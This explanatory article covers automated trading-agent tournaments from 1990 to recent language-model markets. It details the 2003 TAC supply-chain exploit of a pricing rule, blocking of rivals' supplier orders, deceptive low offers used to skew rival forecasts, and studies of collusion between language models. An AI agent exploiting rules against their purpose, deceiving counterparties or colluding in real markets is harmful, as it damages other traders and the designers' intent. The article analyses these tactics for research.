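# What automated trading-agent tournaments reveal about strategic behaviour among AI agents

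## How trading-agent tournaments work

A trading agent is a computer program that buys, sells or negotiates in a market without a person approving each move. In a trading-agent tournament, organisers build a simulated market and publish its rules, and teams of researchers write programs that compete in it for profit. Researchers have run such contests since 1990, partly to learn which strategies earn money and how a market behaves when software does all the trading. More recently, they have run similar markets with language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model rather than from hand-written trading rules.

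### From Santa Fe to language models

The series begins with a tournament organised by the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The rulebook for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), cites Robert Axelrod's earlier contest among programs playing the prisoner's dilemma as the tournament's inspiration. Entrants would share $10,000 in proportion to their trading profits. The double auction had so far proved too complex for formal game theory, and the organisers hoped to learn more about it by having many programs compete.

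Play began in March 1990. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) reported that prices typically converged to the competitive level, where the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer, and that the programs captured nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared 30 of the entries and found that a program using a simple rule of thumb earned significantly more than programs built on statistical forecasts. The simple program was a sniper, which waits while others bid and steps in only when a deal is nearly made or time is running out.

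The Trading Agent Competition (TAC) followed in July 2000, with 18 entrants from six countries. *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002) describes a game in which eight programs at a time acted as travel agents. Each bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for eight clients through 28 simultaneous auctions. In 2003 the competition added a supply-chain game, TAC SCM, in which six agents buy components, assemble computers and sell them. In the 2007 market design game, entrants instead wrote the rules and fees of a marketplace, and the organisers supplied the traders.

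A separate series, the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), started in 2010. According to its *Call for Submissions*, it has included a Supply Chain Management League since 2019, in which each program runs a factory and negotiates its purchases and sales in two-party talks, several of which can run at once. The league is still active. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) cites two 2025 studies among its predecessors: an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues on collusion between language models in double auctions, and Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench, the forerunner of an arena where models run competing vending-machine businesses.

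### Rounds, logs and scores

The 2003 supply-chain tournament shows the usual format. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes it from the perspective of the University of Michigan team behind the agent Deep Maize. Twenty programs took part. A qualifying round in June served mainly for debugging. Two seeding rounds in July, of 60 and then 66 games per program, determined each program's place in the semifinals, which 18 programs reached. The semifinals and final ran live over three days in August at a conference in Acapulco. Each game covers 220 simulated days, with 15 seconds of computing time per day, so it takes about an hour.

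After every game the server released a log of each order, bid and production decision. Teams read these logs closely, and the Michigan group compiled what it called dossiers on its rivals' opening moves. Most programs ran on computers at the teams' home institutions and connected to the game server over the internet, so designers could rewrite them between rounds in response to what they had read. In the earlier Santa Fe tournament, by contrast, entrants handed over their source code and the institute ran it, though they could practise beforehand on an exchange that opened every hour.

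Organisers also change the rules, usually between years. They changed the 2003 rule for how suppliers set prices after one season, because entrants found it profitable to place enormous orders on the first day.

Scores are based mostly on profit. In TAC SCM, the score is total profit at the end of the simulated year, with leftover stock counted as worthless. In the travel game, it is the value of the clients' trips minus what the agent spent on them. Each trip is worth 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day the arrival or departure differs from the client's preferred date, plus bonuses for a good hotel and entertainment. The market design game needed different measures because its entrants were marketplaces. *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us* (Niu, Cai and colleagues, 2009) lists three, weighted equally: a marketplace's share of all profits, its share of the traders, and the proportion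 of its orders that it matched. The organisers counted only some of the days and didn't reveal which ones until they had passed.

Scores vary widely from game to game, so organisers average over many games, but the ranking remains uncertain even then. In one Supply Chain Management League run of 4,620 simulations, reported in ANAC's *Tournament 19206 Results*, the top program averaged 8,798 points and led the second by 245, while its results had a standard deviation of 4,933. Another entrant finished last of 22 in one run and tenth in a later one, with the same version of its code.

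### Two ways of striking a deal

Trade in TAC SCM starts with a request for quotes, a buyer's message asking a seller to offer a price for a stated quantity and delivery date. The seller answers with an offer, which the buyer accepts or rejects. Suppose an agent asks a supplier for 500 processors by day 30. The supplier can make only 300 by then, so it offers either 300 on day 30 or all 500 on day 36, at $80 each. The agent takes the 300 and owes $24,000. If it builds each processor into a computer with $900 of other parts, and customers accept its quote of $1,100, it earns $120 per computer. These figures are invented, but the supplier's offer of a partial or a late delivery follows the game's rules. A supplier sets capacity aside as soon as it makes an offer, before the buyer has answered, and this rule mattered a good deal for what entrants later did.

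In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks at the same time, and a trade occurs when the two meet. The Santa Fe version alternates two kinds of step. First everyone may improve on the best price so far. Then the holder of the best bid and the holder of the best ask, and nobody else, may accept the other's price. The rulebook follows a seller whose first unit costs her 100:

| Round of bidding | Best bid | Best ask | Result |
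| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75 | 410 (hers) | no trade |
| 2 | 130 | 330 (a rival's) | no trade |
| 3 | 175 | 250 (hers) | she accepts 175 |

She makes 75, but would have made 150 if the buyer had given way first and accepted her ask of 250. Each side therefore gains if the other loses patience, but whoever holds out risks being overtaken by a competitor in the next round of bidding. The rulebook already mentioned the option of staying behind the leaders until a deal looked imminent, and noted that this required good knowledge of how the others would behave.

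Some double auctions have only one step. In the version that *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses to test language models, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing the others. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. Each pair trades at the midpoint, so a bid of 175 and an ask of 125 produce a sale at 150.

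### Equilibrium, and how to estimate one

A trader's best strategy depends on what the others do. The standard tool for reasoning about this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. If *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, *s*\*ᵢ its equilibrium strategy and *s*\*₋ᵢ the equilibrium strategies of everyone else, then *u*ᵢ(*s*\*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ.

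Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. If both price high, each earns 10. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. If both price low, each earns 5. Either seller can raise its earnings from 10 to 14 by undercutting, so two high prices are not an equilibrium. Two low prices are an equilibrium, because a seller that raised its price alone would fall from 5 to 2. This equilibrium leaves both sellers worse off than if both priced high, but neither can bring that about alone.

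A game can also have several equilibria. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes two friends choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If they go to the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium. The third equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Each friend goes to their own favourite 60% of the time and gets only 1.2 on average, because they so often end up at different concerts.

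Nobody can write out a payoff table like this for TAC SCM, where a strategy is a whole program and a game involves thousands of decisions. Empirical game analysis estimates the table instead. Researchers pick a handful of strategies, simulate many games for each combination, treat the average scores as payoffs, and look for the equilibria of the resulting game.

In a small example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder always offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would be worth to it. Because the bidders are interchangeable, only ten of the 27 possible combinations of fractions are distinct. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of these. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so no bidder gains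 by switching alone. All three using 0.3 is the only equilibrium in which each bidder sticks to one fraction.

It is the only equilibrium by a narrow margin. When all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who drops to 0.3 earns 36.9. That gain is so small that a sampling error of about 0.1 could have hidden a second equilibrium, in which every bidder is worse off than in the first.

The method's other weakness is that it covers only the strategies someone thought to include. Wellman and colleagues also simulated one bidder switching alone to 0.4, who earns 50.48 and so gains nothing by switching, but their example contains no bidder who offers 0.2. Adding strategies greatly increases the simulation time. Six players choosing between two strategies have seven distinct combinations, and with three strategies they have 28. At an hour a game, running each of those 28 combinations thirty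 times in TAC SCM would take 840 hours.

### What outsiders' entries add, and why reruns are necessary

A researcher who builds a market model and also writes every trader in it tends to find what the model was built to show. Wellman and colleagues, writing about the 2001 event, called this a great source of fragility, because a strategy's performance depends on all the others. Data from real markets would help, but firms with successful trading programs keep them secret, and firms with unsuccessful ones are almost as reluctant to discuss them.

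Estelle and colleagues point out that someone other than the investigator designs a tournament's game, and that the investigator has no control over who enters, so agents can behave in ways nobody planned for. The rules are also exact, and anyone with the software can play the same game again, whereas a stock-market crash can't be rerun.

The published ranking is the weakest part of the evidence. In the 24-game travel final of 2001, livingagents beat ATTac by 3,670 points to 3,622. When the organisers adjusted the scores for how much they estimated each program had gained or lost from the random draw of clients, ATTac led by 3,664 to 3,604. Technical failures distort scores even more. Harvard's entry in the 2003 supply-chain semifinals lost an average of $32.95 million a game, largely because it lost $364 million in one game when its connection failed. Without that game, it averaged a profit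 of $8.46 million.

An agent's result also depends on the field, the set of agents competing. In 2001 the organisers re-entered the previous year's top scorer, with one line changed to fit the new rules, and it came thirteenth of 19 in the seeding round. The other agents had probably improved. But Wellman, Cheng and colleagues (2003), in *Trading Agents Competing*, caution that it is not strictly fair to judge an agent against a field it was not designed for.

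A more recent contest shows how much the conditions of play can affect the results. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, had nine kinds of negotiating program bargain over freight prices, with carriers selling transport and shippers buying it. One program had learned by trial and error in isolated one-to-one negotiations. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, so a tournament held only under that condition would have ranked it first. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for customers, the share of negotiations in which it got a customer fell from 62% to 16%.

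Researchers therefore replay the game after the tournament, changing one thing at a time. To isolate the effect of large first-day orders, Estelle and colleagues made two versions of the agent Deep Maize that differed only in their first-day orders, and played at least 30 games with every mix of the two. They also corrected for luck in customer demand, using 200,000 simulated demand histories. Playing that many real games would have taken 22.8 years. Such reruns give more reliable answers than the tournament, but to narrower questions, because six players running variants of one program are much less varied than the field in Acapulco.

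### Who chooses the strategy

A hand-written agent's code specifies its strategy. The simplest program in the freight tournament is a good example. On a route with a reference price of $2,000, a carrier may ask between $1,850 and $2,150. The program opens near the top of that range and lowers its price in steps that shrink by a fixed ratio. It accepts any offer above a threshold that falls as its turns run out, and on its last turn it accepts anything above the floor. Anyone who reads the code can work out beforehand how the program will respond to a given series of offers.

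A language-model agent gets a page of instructions in plain English. The buyer's prompt in *Who Should Know What?* gives the item's value to the buyer, explains how the auction pairs bids with asks, and instructs the model to submit a bid that maximises its expected payoff. The model must return a number and one sentence of reasoning. The prompt contains no advice on how far below its value to bid, so the model has to decide that during play.

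This does not necessarily make it a better trader. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered nine language models, which lost significantly to the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One model closed almost no deals because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit. All nine were small enough to run on a single workstation, so the result is a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

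The more important difference for interpreting the evidence is where new strategies come from. In the older tournaments people invented them, generally between rounds. In the hours after the first semifinal of 2003, for example, the Deep Maize team enabled a tactic it had never tried against other entrants, and its program used the tactic the next morning. The programs that ordered more and more aggressively that summer did so because their designers kept revising them. Their behaviour is good evidence about the incentives in the rules and what capable people will do once they notice them, but it is not evidence that a program would have found the same trick unaided.

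A language model can find a tactic in the middle of a game and use it on the next move, before any person has seen it. Some strategies are harder to credit to either a person or the program. The freight program found its own strategy by trial and error, but it did so in training, and the organisers froze it before the tournament began. People also write the language model's prompt, so an instruction to maximise profit may account for some of what looks like the model's own idea.

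## Exploiting a pricing rule in the 2003 supply-chain tournament

In the first season of TAC SCM, the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, several teams noticed that suppliers never charged less than on the first day. They programmed their agents to order huge numbers of components that day, before anyone could know how many computers customers would want. The Michigan team called this tactic day-0 procurement, because the game numbers its days from zero. The first teams to use it made a lot of money, but once most teams were using it, all six agents lost money in some games.

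Day-0 procurement is a case of rule exploitation, which means profiting from a permitted move in a way that defeats the purpose of the rule that permits it. It differs from cheating, which breaks a rule, for instance by hacking the game server to read rivals' orders. It also differs from using a software fault, where the program departs from the written rules, as when a server pays twice for one delivery.

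Ordinary good play also fits that last description, and it can hurt rivals just as badly. An agent that forecasts demand well and books parts a few weeks ahead, while suppliers are idle, is presumably using the suppliers' discount as the designers intended. So anyone who calls a move exploitation has to say what the rule was for. The rule's purpose isn't written in the code, and designers sometimes work it out only after watching someone defeat it.

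### The game and its price formula

The six agents in a game buy from eight suppliers, each of which makes two components. A computer needs a processor, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk, and the ten types of component combine into 16 models. Each agent's factory can build about 360 computers a day. An agent may send each supplier up to ten requests for quotes a day. Customers send requests for quotes to the agents, and the agent with the lowest price wins the order.

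Each agent starts with an empty bank account and has 220 days to make money. Leftover stock is worth nothing, a rule that *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) describes as a penalty for hoarding.

In 2003 every supplier set its prices by one formula:

price = base price × (1 − ½ × free capacity / nominal capacity)

The base price is a fixed catalogue figure for each component. Nominal capacity is 500 units a day, multiplied by the number of days until delivery. Free capacity is whatever part of that the supplier hasn't already committed to existing orders. Take a component with a base price of $200 (an invented figure) and a delivery date 40 days away, so that nominal capacity is 20,000 units:

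| Units already on order | Free capacity | Price per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20,000 | $100 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | $125 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $150 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | $190 |

On day 0 nobody has ordered anything, so free capacity equals nominal capacity and every component costs half its base price, whatever the delivery date. This is the lowest possible price, because free capacity can't exceed nominal capacity. A buyer who waits can at best pay the same price later, if the supplier is idle.

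The formula also has no term for the size of the request, so an agent that asked for 8,000 units on day 0 paid the same unit price as one that asked for ten. In most markets, a very large order would raise the price. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues report in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game* that Whitebear, Cornell's agent, bought all its components on day 0 of each game in the 2003 final and paid on average exactly 50% of the base price.

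Almost any sale looked profitable to an agent that had bought its parts at half price. The most a customer would pay for a computer varied at random between 75% and 125% of the combined base price of its parts. *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM* (Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a computer model whose parts had a combined base price of $1,850. An agent that bought them on day 0 paid $925, while the lowest customer limit was about $1,388. An agent that paid the full $1,850 could sell at a profit to only about half the customers.

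### Does day-0 procurement fit the definition?

Exploiting the pricing rule was certainly permitted. The formula appeared in the published specification, and McMillen (2003) copied it into an undergraduate thesis in May, more than a month before the first qualifying game. McMillen pointed out that an agent able to predict its needs might buy a large share of its supplies at half price. He also predicted that an agent could monopolise a component with one very large order on the first day, given some luck in how the supplier ordered its requests. The server applied the formula as written, so agents that used it were not exploiting a fault in the server.

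The purpose of the formula is harder to establish. Collins and colleagues, who include Norman Sadeh, who conceived the game, write that the game was supposed to reward careful risk management while remaining "free of unintended exploitable weaknesses". A discount for idle capacity gives agents a reason to track how busy suppliers are and to weigh buying now against buying later throughout the year. An agent that buys most of its parts on day 0 gets the discount without doing that work. On this reading, day-0 procurement exploits the rule. Collins and colleagues say much the same when they write that the first version let agents manipulate the game "in unintended ways".

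They wrote that seven years later, though, when they already knew the 2003 results. There is also no clear line between prudent early buying and exploitation. An order for 500 processors on day 0 looks like good planning and an order for 8,000 of every component doesn't, but the same formula applies to both. The tactic was also obvious and didn't require bad faith. Pardoe and Stone (2004), in *TacTex-03*, describe buying in bulk on the first day as "one obvious strategy".

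Agents can see only the highest and lowest prices at which each computer model sold the day before, so in later seasons some made a few isolated offers far below the market price to distort their rivals' price forecasts. This was deceptive, but the designers wanted strategic behaviour, and Collins and colleagues don't count it as subverting the game.

### How the tactic spread

TacTex, the University of Texas agent that Pardoe and Stone built, was the first to use day-0 procurement aggressively. In its first qualifying game in June, it asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component it made, or 16 days of the supplier's output. Together, these orders were enough for 32,000 computers, about 88 days of work for TacTex's factory. TacTex won the qualifying round with an average profit of $33.65 million a game, more than twice the runner-up's $15.09 million. Jackaroo, from the University of Western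 Sydney, spread similar orders over the first seven days. The Michigan team spotted this from Jackaroo's bank balance, which climbed steadily and then fell sharply each time a large delivery arrived.

During the first seeding round, from 7 to 11 July, Estelle and colleagues saw five of the successful agents order very large quantities on day 0 and very little afterwards. By the second round, a week later, most agents were doing it. The Michigan team had noticed the incentive in the rules but had chosen not to exploit it, partly to avoid encouraging the others. Its agent, Deep Maize, came tenth in that round, behind nine agents that all used day-0 procurement. It made $7.49 million a game, against TacTex's $32.97 million.

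Nobody mentioned the tactic on the competition's message boards. Estelle and colleagues suspect that entrants kept quiet because they recognised its strategic value. Their silence didn't slow the tactic's spread much, since anyone could see the orders in the game logs. But it may have delayed a change to the pricing formula, because the boards were an obvious place to ask for one. The organisers didn't revise the formula until the season was over.

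The formula gave reluctant teams a reason to join in. If rivals have booked 80% of a supplier's capacity for the next 100 days, an agent that waited pays 90% of the base price, where the early buyers paid 50%, and may wait months for delivery. As day-0 orders grew, waiting became worse, so the safest response was to order more on day 0.

TacTex's own requests grew accordingly. By the later rounds, it was asking each supplier for 8,800, 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 units of each component, or 17,050 in all. If all six agents in a game had done the same, they would have requested 102,300 units of each component from a supplier that makes about 110,000 in the entire game.

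### Buying before demand is known

In TAC SCM, the average number of customer requests a day starts at a random point between 80 and 320, then drifts within that range by up to about 5% a day. At the steepest rate of decline, it falls from 300 to 80 in 26 days. It tends to stay near one end of the range, more often the low end. Since the average request is for 10.5 computers, average demand can range from about 840 to 3,360 computers a day.

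An agent that buys its parts month by month can buy fewer in a slump, but one that bought them on day 0 has already committed the money and can change only the price of its computers. If the best offer for the model whose parts cost $925 at half price is $700, the agent loses $225 by selling, but it loses all $925 by holding the computer until the game ends. It should sell, and so should its five rivals, which also have surplus stock and are bidding for the same customers.

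When deciding which orders to fill, TacTex's code valued each component at what it would cost to replace. If the agent already had enough of a component to last the whole game, that cost was zero. This correctly ignores money already spent, but when six agents all hold more parts than they can use, it lets prices fall below what the computers cost to make.

Ketter and colleagues, who built the University of Minnesota's agent, describe two games that show how much demand could affect profits. In one, customers sent about 300 requests a day, and all six agents made between $7.89 million and $31.23 million. In the other, customers sent about 99 a day, and all six agents lost between $10.43 million and $39.83 million. Customers in the second game asked for roughly 229,000 computers in total. If each of the six agents had bought everything TacTex requested, together they would have had parts for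 409,000. The line-ups differed a little and not every agent's orders are known, so the comparison is only an illustration. Pardoe and Stone saw the same pattern throughout the preliminary rounds. Agents that ordered on the first day tended to score very high in high-demand games and below zero in low-demand ones.

TacTex requested as many components as it could possibly use, then waited until the second day, when the supplier offers and first customer requests arrived. It estimated the year's demand from the customer requests and declined the offers it no longer needed. This reduced its losses when demand started low, but didn't help when demand started high and then collapsed.

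The rush also left agents waiting for matching parts. Suppliers handled first-day requests in random order, so an agent might get thousands of processors in the first weeks and the matching motherboards months later. In one heat of the second semifinal, all six agents ordered early. Their first-day requests led to combined orders averaging 70,744 units of each component from each supplier, or about 141 days of production. Pardoe and Stone report that agents in this heat rarely had enough parts to start production before about day 50, and that some still couldn't produce on day 100. Every agent lost money on average, from $4.83 million a game for Brown University's Botticelli to $29.91 million for the University of Maryland's entry.

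The danger was hard to see in earlier rounds. Most preliminary games included some weak agents, and sometimes an agent was missing, so agents that ordered early faced less competition for customers.

Still, the tournament results don't show that large first-day orders caused the losses. In one heat of the first semifinal, agents ordered an average of 59,390 units per component and made $2.97 million each, while agents in the other heat ordered 46,989 and lost $3.05 million each. The agents also differed in many other ways, and each heat had only nine games, so chance differences in demand could easily have hidden the effect of order size.

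### Aggressive against baseline

To remove those differences, the Michigan team ran a controlled experiment with two versions of Deep Maize. The aggressive version requested large quantities from every supplier on day 0. The baseline version treated day 0 like any other day and ordered what it expected to need, plus a small reserve.

Each additional aggressive agent cut the six agents' total profit by $20.9 million on average. On that trend, total profit would be about $125 million lower with six aggressive agents than with none. Yet aggressive and baseline agents' profits in the same game typically differed by around $10 million, and the incentives favoured an aggressive majority.

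Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose an agent gains $5 million (an invented figure) by switching to the aggressive strategy, while total profit falls by $20.9 million. The other five agents must then lose $25.9 million together, or about $5.2 million each. The agent that switches bears none of that loss, so switching is sensible. But if all six switch, each gains $5 million from its own decision and loses about $26 million from the other five, leaving it roughly $21 million worse off than if nobody had switched.

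The gain from switching varied in the experiment, unlike in this example. In the only equilibrium where each agent sticks to one strategy, four agents are aggressive and two use the baseline strategy. None of the six would gain by switching alone. A fifth aggressive agent would presumably have competed for parts that the first four had already claimed, and added to a glut of computers. In the earlier example of two sellers, by contrast, undercutting was the better choice whatever the other seller did. But mutual restraint failed for the same reason in both cases. If all six agents had used the baseline strategy, any one of them could have gained by switching.

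The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each of the six agents independently chooses to be aggressive with probability 0.82. On average about five of the six are aggressive, and in about 30% of games all six are. Each agent loses an average of $9.59 million whichever strategy it draws, so it would not reduce its losses by always being baseline.

These are losses for the six sellers, but customers gained from the price wars because they often bought computers for less than the agents had spent on them. Other losses benefited nobody, such as those from factories standing idle for lack of one part and from components left over on the last day.

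### Strategies the experiment left out

The experiment gave agents only two strategies, and neither let them stay out of the market. An agent that never buys anything scores zero, which beats an average loss of $9.59 million, so the symmetric equilibrium would not hold if agents could also do nothing. Zero was also better than the average score of any of the six agents in that disastrous semifinal heat, although the others would probably have lost less with one fewer competitor. No team wanted to build an agent that did nothing, but a real firm facing those losses would consider leaving the market.

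The experiment also tested only the two extremes. Real entrants chose how much to order on day 0, and TacTex could cut its order a day later. In the games of the final, RedAgent, the McGill University program that won the tournament, bought 41% of its components on day 0 and 40% after day 2, so it fits neither extreme. Both tested strategies were also versions of Deep Maize, which was designed for steady trading throughout the year. An aggressive agent with a better sales strategy might have lost less, which would have changed the equilibrium.

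The figure of 0.82 is therefore specific to two particular programs and should not be read as a forecast of how many entrants in an open field will order early. The evidence that agents have an incentive to order early is stronger. Entrants in the real tournament also shifted towards early ordering within about a month, and in the heat where every agent did so, they lost an average of $17.51 million each, a worse result than the experiment's equilibrium. The experiment's main comparison also excluded a third kind of first-day order, which Deep Maize used in the second semifinal to stop its rivals from buying.

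## Blocking rivals' orders

Blocking is placing requests to use up a supplier's capacity so that rivals cannot order. In the second semifinal of the 2003 supply-chain tournament, Deep Maize did this to every supplier at once by asking for far more components than it could use. It came second in its heat, where the six agents made money on average, while all six in the other heat lost money. A year later another agent, FreeAgent, won the final with a narrower version of the same tactic. Two of its five rivals lost millions and ended the game with thousands of parts they could not assemble.

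### What counts as blocking

Blocking has to be identified by its purpose, because any large order leaves less for everyone else. A hoarder buys goods to use or resell and would want them even with no competitors, whereas a blocker sends its request to deprive rivals and would have no reason to send it if it were alone in the market.

An agent that corners a component can profit both from having it and from its rivals' lack of it. McMillen (2003), in *Toward the Development of an Intelligent Agent*, pointed out that such an agent could win every customer order that needed the component and charge each customer's maximum price. If it cornered all the processors, no rival could build a computer. McMillen also noted that parts left over at the end are not a pure loss to an agent that bought them partly to keep them from others.

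Turning down offers doesn't prove that an agent was trying to block rivals either. TacTex also declined offers it no longer needed, but it had requested parts for about 68,000 computers and could conceivably have used them all, since one factory could build about 79,000 in a game. Deep Maize requested parts for 340,000, and its designers said they wanted to stop suppliers from making reasonable offers to anyone else that day.

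A blocker acts alone, whereas colluding sellers cooperate to keep prices up, as in the price-fixing experiments with language models. In both cases, though, sellers may supply less and earn more.

Suppliers were a good target because parts were scarce. Together, the suppliers could provide parts for about 2,000 computers a day, slightly fewer than the six factories could build. Ketter and colleagues had concluded before the tournament that the supply of parts would most often be the limit on production.

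### The 85,000-unit request

After seeing agents compete to order early, the Michigan team decided that the only way to stop this was to place its own requests ahead of the other agents' first-day requests. It expected blocking one day to be enough because prices were less attractive after the first day.

On day 0, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component it made, for delivery by day 30. This was 170 days' work, so the supplier could not deliver on time and made two offers instead. One was for whatever it could finish by day 30, which was at most 14,000 units. The other was for all 85,000 on the earliest possible date, around day 172.

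The supplier reserved all its capacity until around day 172 just by making the second offer. It then turned to the remaining requests from other agents. A rival that wanted 4,000 hard disks by day 40 could get them only in the last seven weeks of a 220-day game, if at all.

The next day, Deep Maize accepted the partial delivery, which meant rejecting the full one and freeing most of the supplier's capacity. By then the rivals had missed their main chance to buy at first-day prices, and many of their programs were not written to retry a large order that had failed.

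The block did not always work, because suppliers handled requests in random order and some rivals' requests came first. If those requests had already taken 50 days of capacity, the supplier could not produce 85,000 units before the game ended, so it made no full offer and reserved no capacity for the blocking request. Three requests the size of TacTex's largest, 8,800 units, would have been enough to cause this.

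Deep Maize's 2003 tactic combined blocking with a good deal of ordinary early buying. If it received the maximum partial delivery from every supplier, it would have parts for 56,000 computers, or about 156 days of work for its factory, at the low first-day prices its rivals had hoped to pay. Estelle and colleagues describe this as a large number, but feasible to use up by the end of the game.

### Why the reputation penalty failed

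The designers had discussed such requests at length while planning the game, and had added a reputation rule to discourage them. Under this rule, a supplier gave lower priority to later requests from an agent that had refused its offers.

Low priority hurts an agent only if others are competing for the same capacity on the same day. In 2003 most agents did the bulk of their buying on day 0, so the Michigan team reasoned that having low priority afterwards might not matter much.

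This was an untested guess, but Deep Maize finished second in both its semifinal heat and the final, which suggests that the penalty did it little harm.

### Results in the semifinal and final

A large delivery of components arrived on day 29, the first sign that the block had worked. Soon after the midpoint of the game, somebody wrote in the tournament chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?", and asked for the administrator.

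In Deep Maize's heat, the agents' combined first-day orders averaged 27,377 units of each component from each supplier, compared with 70,744 in the heat without blocking. Agents made an average of $7.02 million per game in Deep Maize's heat and lost an average of $17.51 million in the other. The figures for Deep Maize's heat exclude the game in which Harvard's agent lost its connection.

The heats had different agents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of blocking. The first semifinal is a partial check, because Deep Maize played in one of its heats without blocking. Agents in that heat lost money on average, while those in the heat without Deep Maize made a profit, so Deep Maize's presence alone doesn't seem to explain the good results a day later.

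Not every agent in the blocked heat prospered. TAC-o-matic, from Uppsala University, lost an average of $13.50 million. RedAgent averaged $25.09 million and PackaTAC averaged $8.70 million. Both bought components throughout the game, so they depended little on day 0.

The final included three agents from each heat, and Deep Maize blocked rivals' orders again in most of the games. All three agents from the unblocked heat did better than they had the day before, although Whitebear still lost money. TacTex went from an average loss of $15.54 million to a profit of $5.02 million.

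TacTex managed this even though it wasn't prepared for the block. Pardoe and Stone report that it received fewer offers than usual and rejected many of those because it assumed it could never get the matching parts. It could probably have bought them after the first day at somewhat higher prices, but its fallback routine took a few days to start and looked only 50 days ahead, a period in which suppliers often had no capacity left. Only one other finalist bought fewer components, yet TacTex came third. Its designers had also changed its code after the semifinal to make it order less, so the block doesn't explain all of the improvement.

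Across the semifinals and final, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million in games with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million in games without it. This difference was only marginally significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. After Estelle and colleagues adjusted for luck in customer demand, the averages were a profit of $5.20 million with blocking and a loss of $1.41 million without it.

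Blocking helped most when demand was low. In the highest-demand games, agents tended to earn less with a blocker present. This makes sense because early buyers do very well when demand is high, and the block prevented most agents from buying early. Since demand in TAC SCM is more often low than high, this pattern favours blocking on average. In a market with usually strong demand, blocking might have reduced sellers' profits.

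### The experiment with a blocker

The Michigan team also repeated its controlled experiment with one of the six agents always blocking. The other five used either the aggressive or the baseline version of Deep Maize.

| | No blocker | One blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of each extra aggressive agent on total profit | −$20.9 million | not significant |
| Typical profit gap between aggressive and baseline agents | about $10 million | about $1 million |
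| Average profit in a symmetric equilibrium | −$9.59 million | $5.92 million or $7.01 million |
| Most an agent could gain by switching when the others all play alike | $10.6 million | $0.97 million |

The blocked game has two profit figures because it has two symmetric equilibria. Agents are aggressive 3% of the time in one and 99% in the other, and both are profitable. The blocker prevents most large first-day orders from succeeding, so it makes little difference how many agents attempt them.

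The researchers had assigned the blocking role, so these results don't show that an agent would choose it. They then analysed a second game, in which all six agents could choose among the aggressive, baseline and blocking strategies. They found four equilibria in which each agent sticks to one strategy, with between one and three blockers. In a symmetric equilibrium, each agent blocks with probability 0.58. At that rate, three or four of the six agents would block in a typical game, and about one game in 180 would have no blocker.

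So blocking did not require any sacrifice for the common good, and the benefit to rivals is a side effect.

The experiment probably understates the harm blocking would do in an open tournament. After a failed day-0 order, every version of Deep Maize went back to buying what it needed as the game went on. An agent designed to rely entirely on day-0 orders would have had no such fallback.

### FreeAgent's version in 2004

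The organisers changed the suppliers' pricing formula for 2004, and partial deliveries became very expensive. *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, by Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, explains that this forced a blocker either to pay the high prices or to refuse the offers and buy later with a bad reputation among suppliers.

FreeAgent chose to buy later, but it limited the risk by blocking only motherboards, memory and hard disks. On day 0 it bought large quantities of processors at low prices, as most of its rivals did. Processors make up about half the cost of a computer's parts, so FreeAgent took the risk of buying later on only the other half. It accepted none of the first-day offers for the parts it was blocking, whereas blocking in 2003 had been accompanied by early buying.

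The six finalists played 14 games. The table shows when each agent ordered its parts other than processors, how many processors it had left at the end, and its average profit.

| Agent | Other parts ordered on day 0 / day 1 / later | Unsold processors | Profit ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreeAgent | 0% / 5% / 95% | 3,516 | 10.28 |
| Mr.UMBC | 29% / 47% / 24% | 713 | 8.65 |
| UMTac-04 | 39% / 60% / 1% | 1,832 | 6.52 |
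| Botticelli | 0% / 0% / 100% | 475 | 0.44 |
| Deep Maize | 46% / 2% / 52% | 12,153 | −5.12 |
| SouthamptonSCM | 54% / 38% / 7% | 13,651 | −10.41 |

Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 recovered by placing another large order the next day. Most of the suppliers' capacity was still uncommitted, so these orders went through at reasonable prices. UMTac-04 paid an average of 61% of the base price for its non-processor parts, the lowest figure in the final, while FreeAgent paid 88%.

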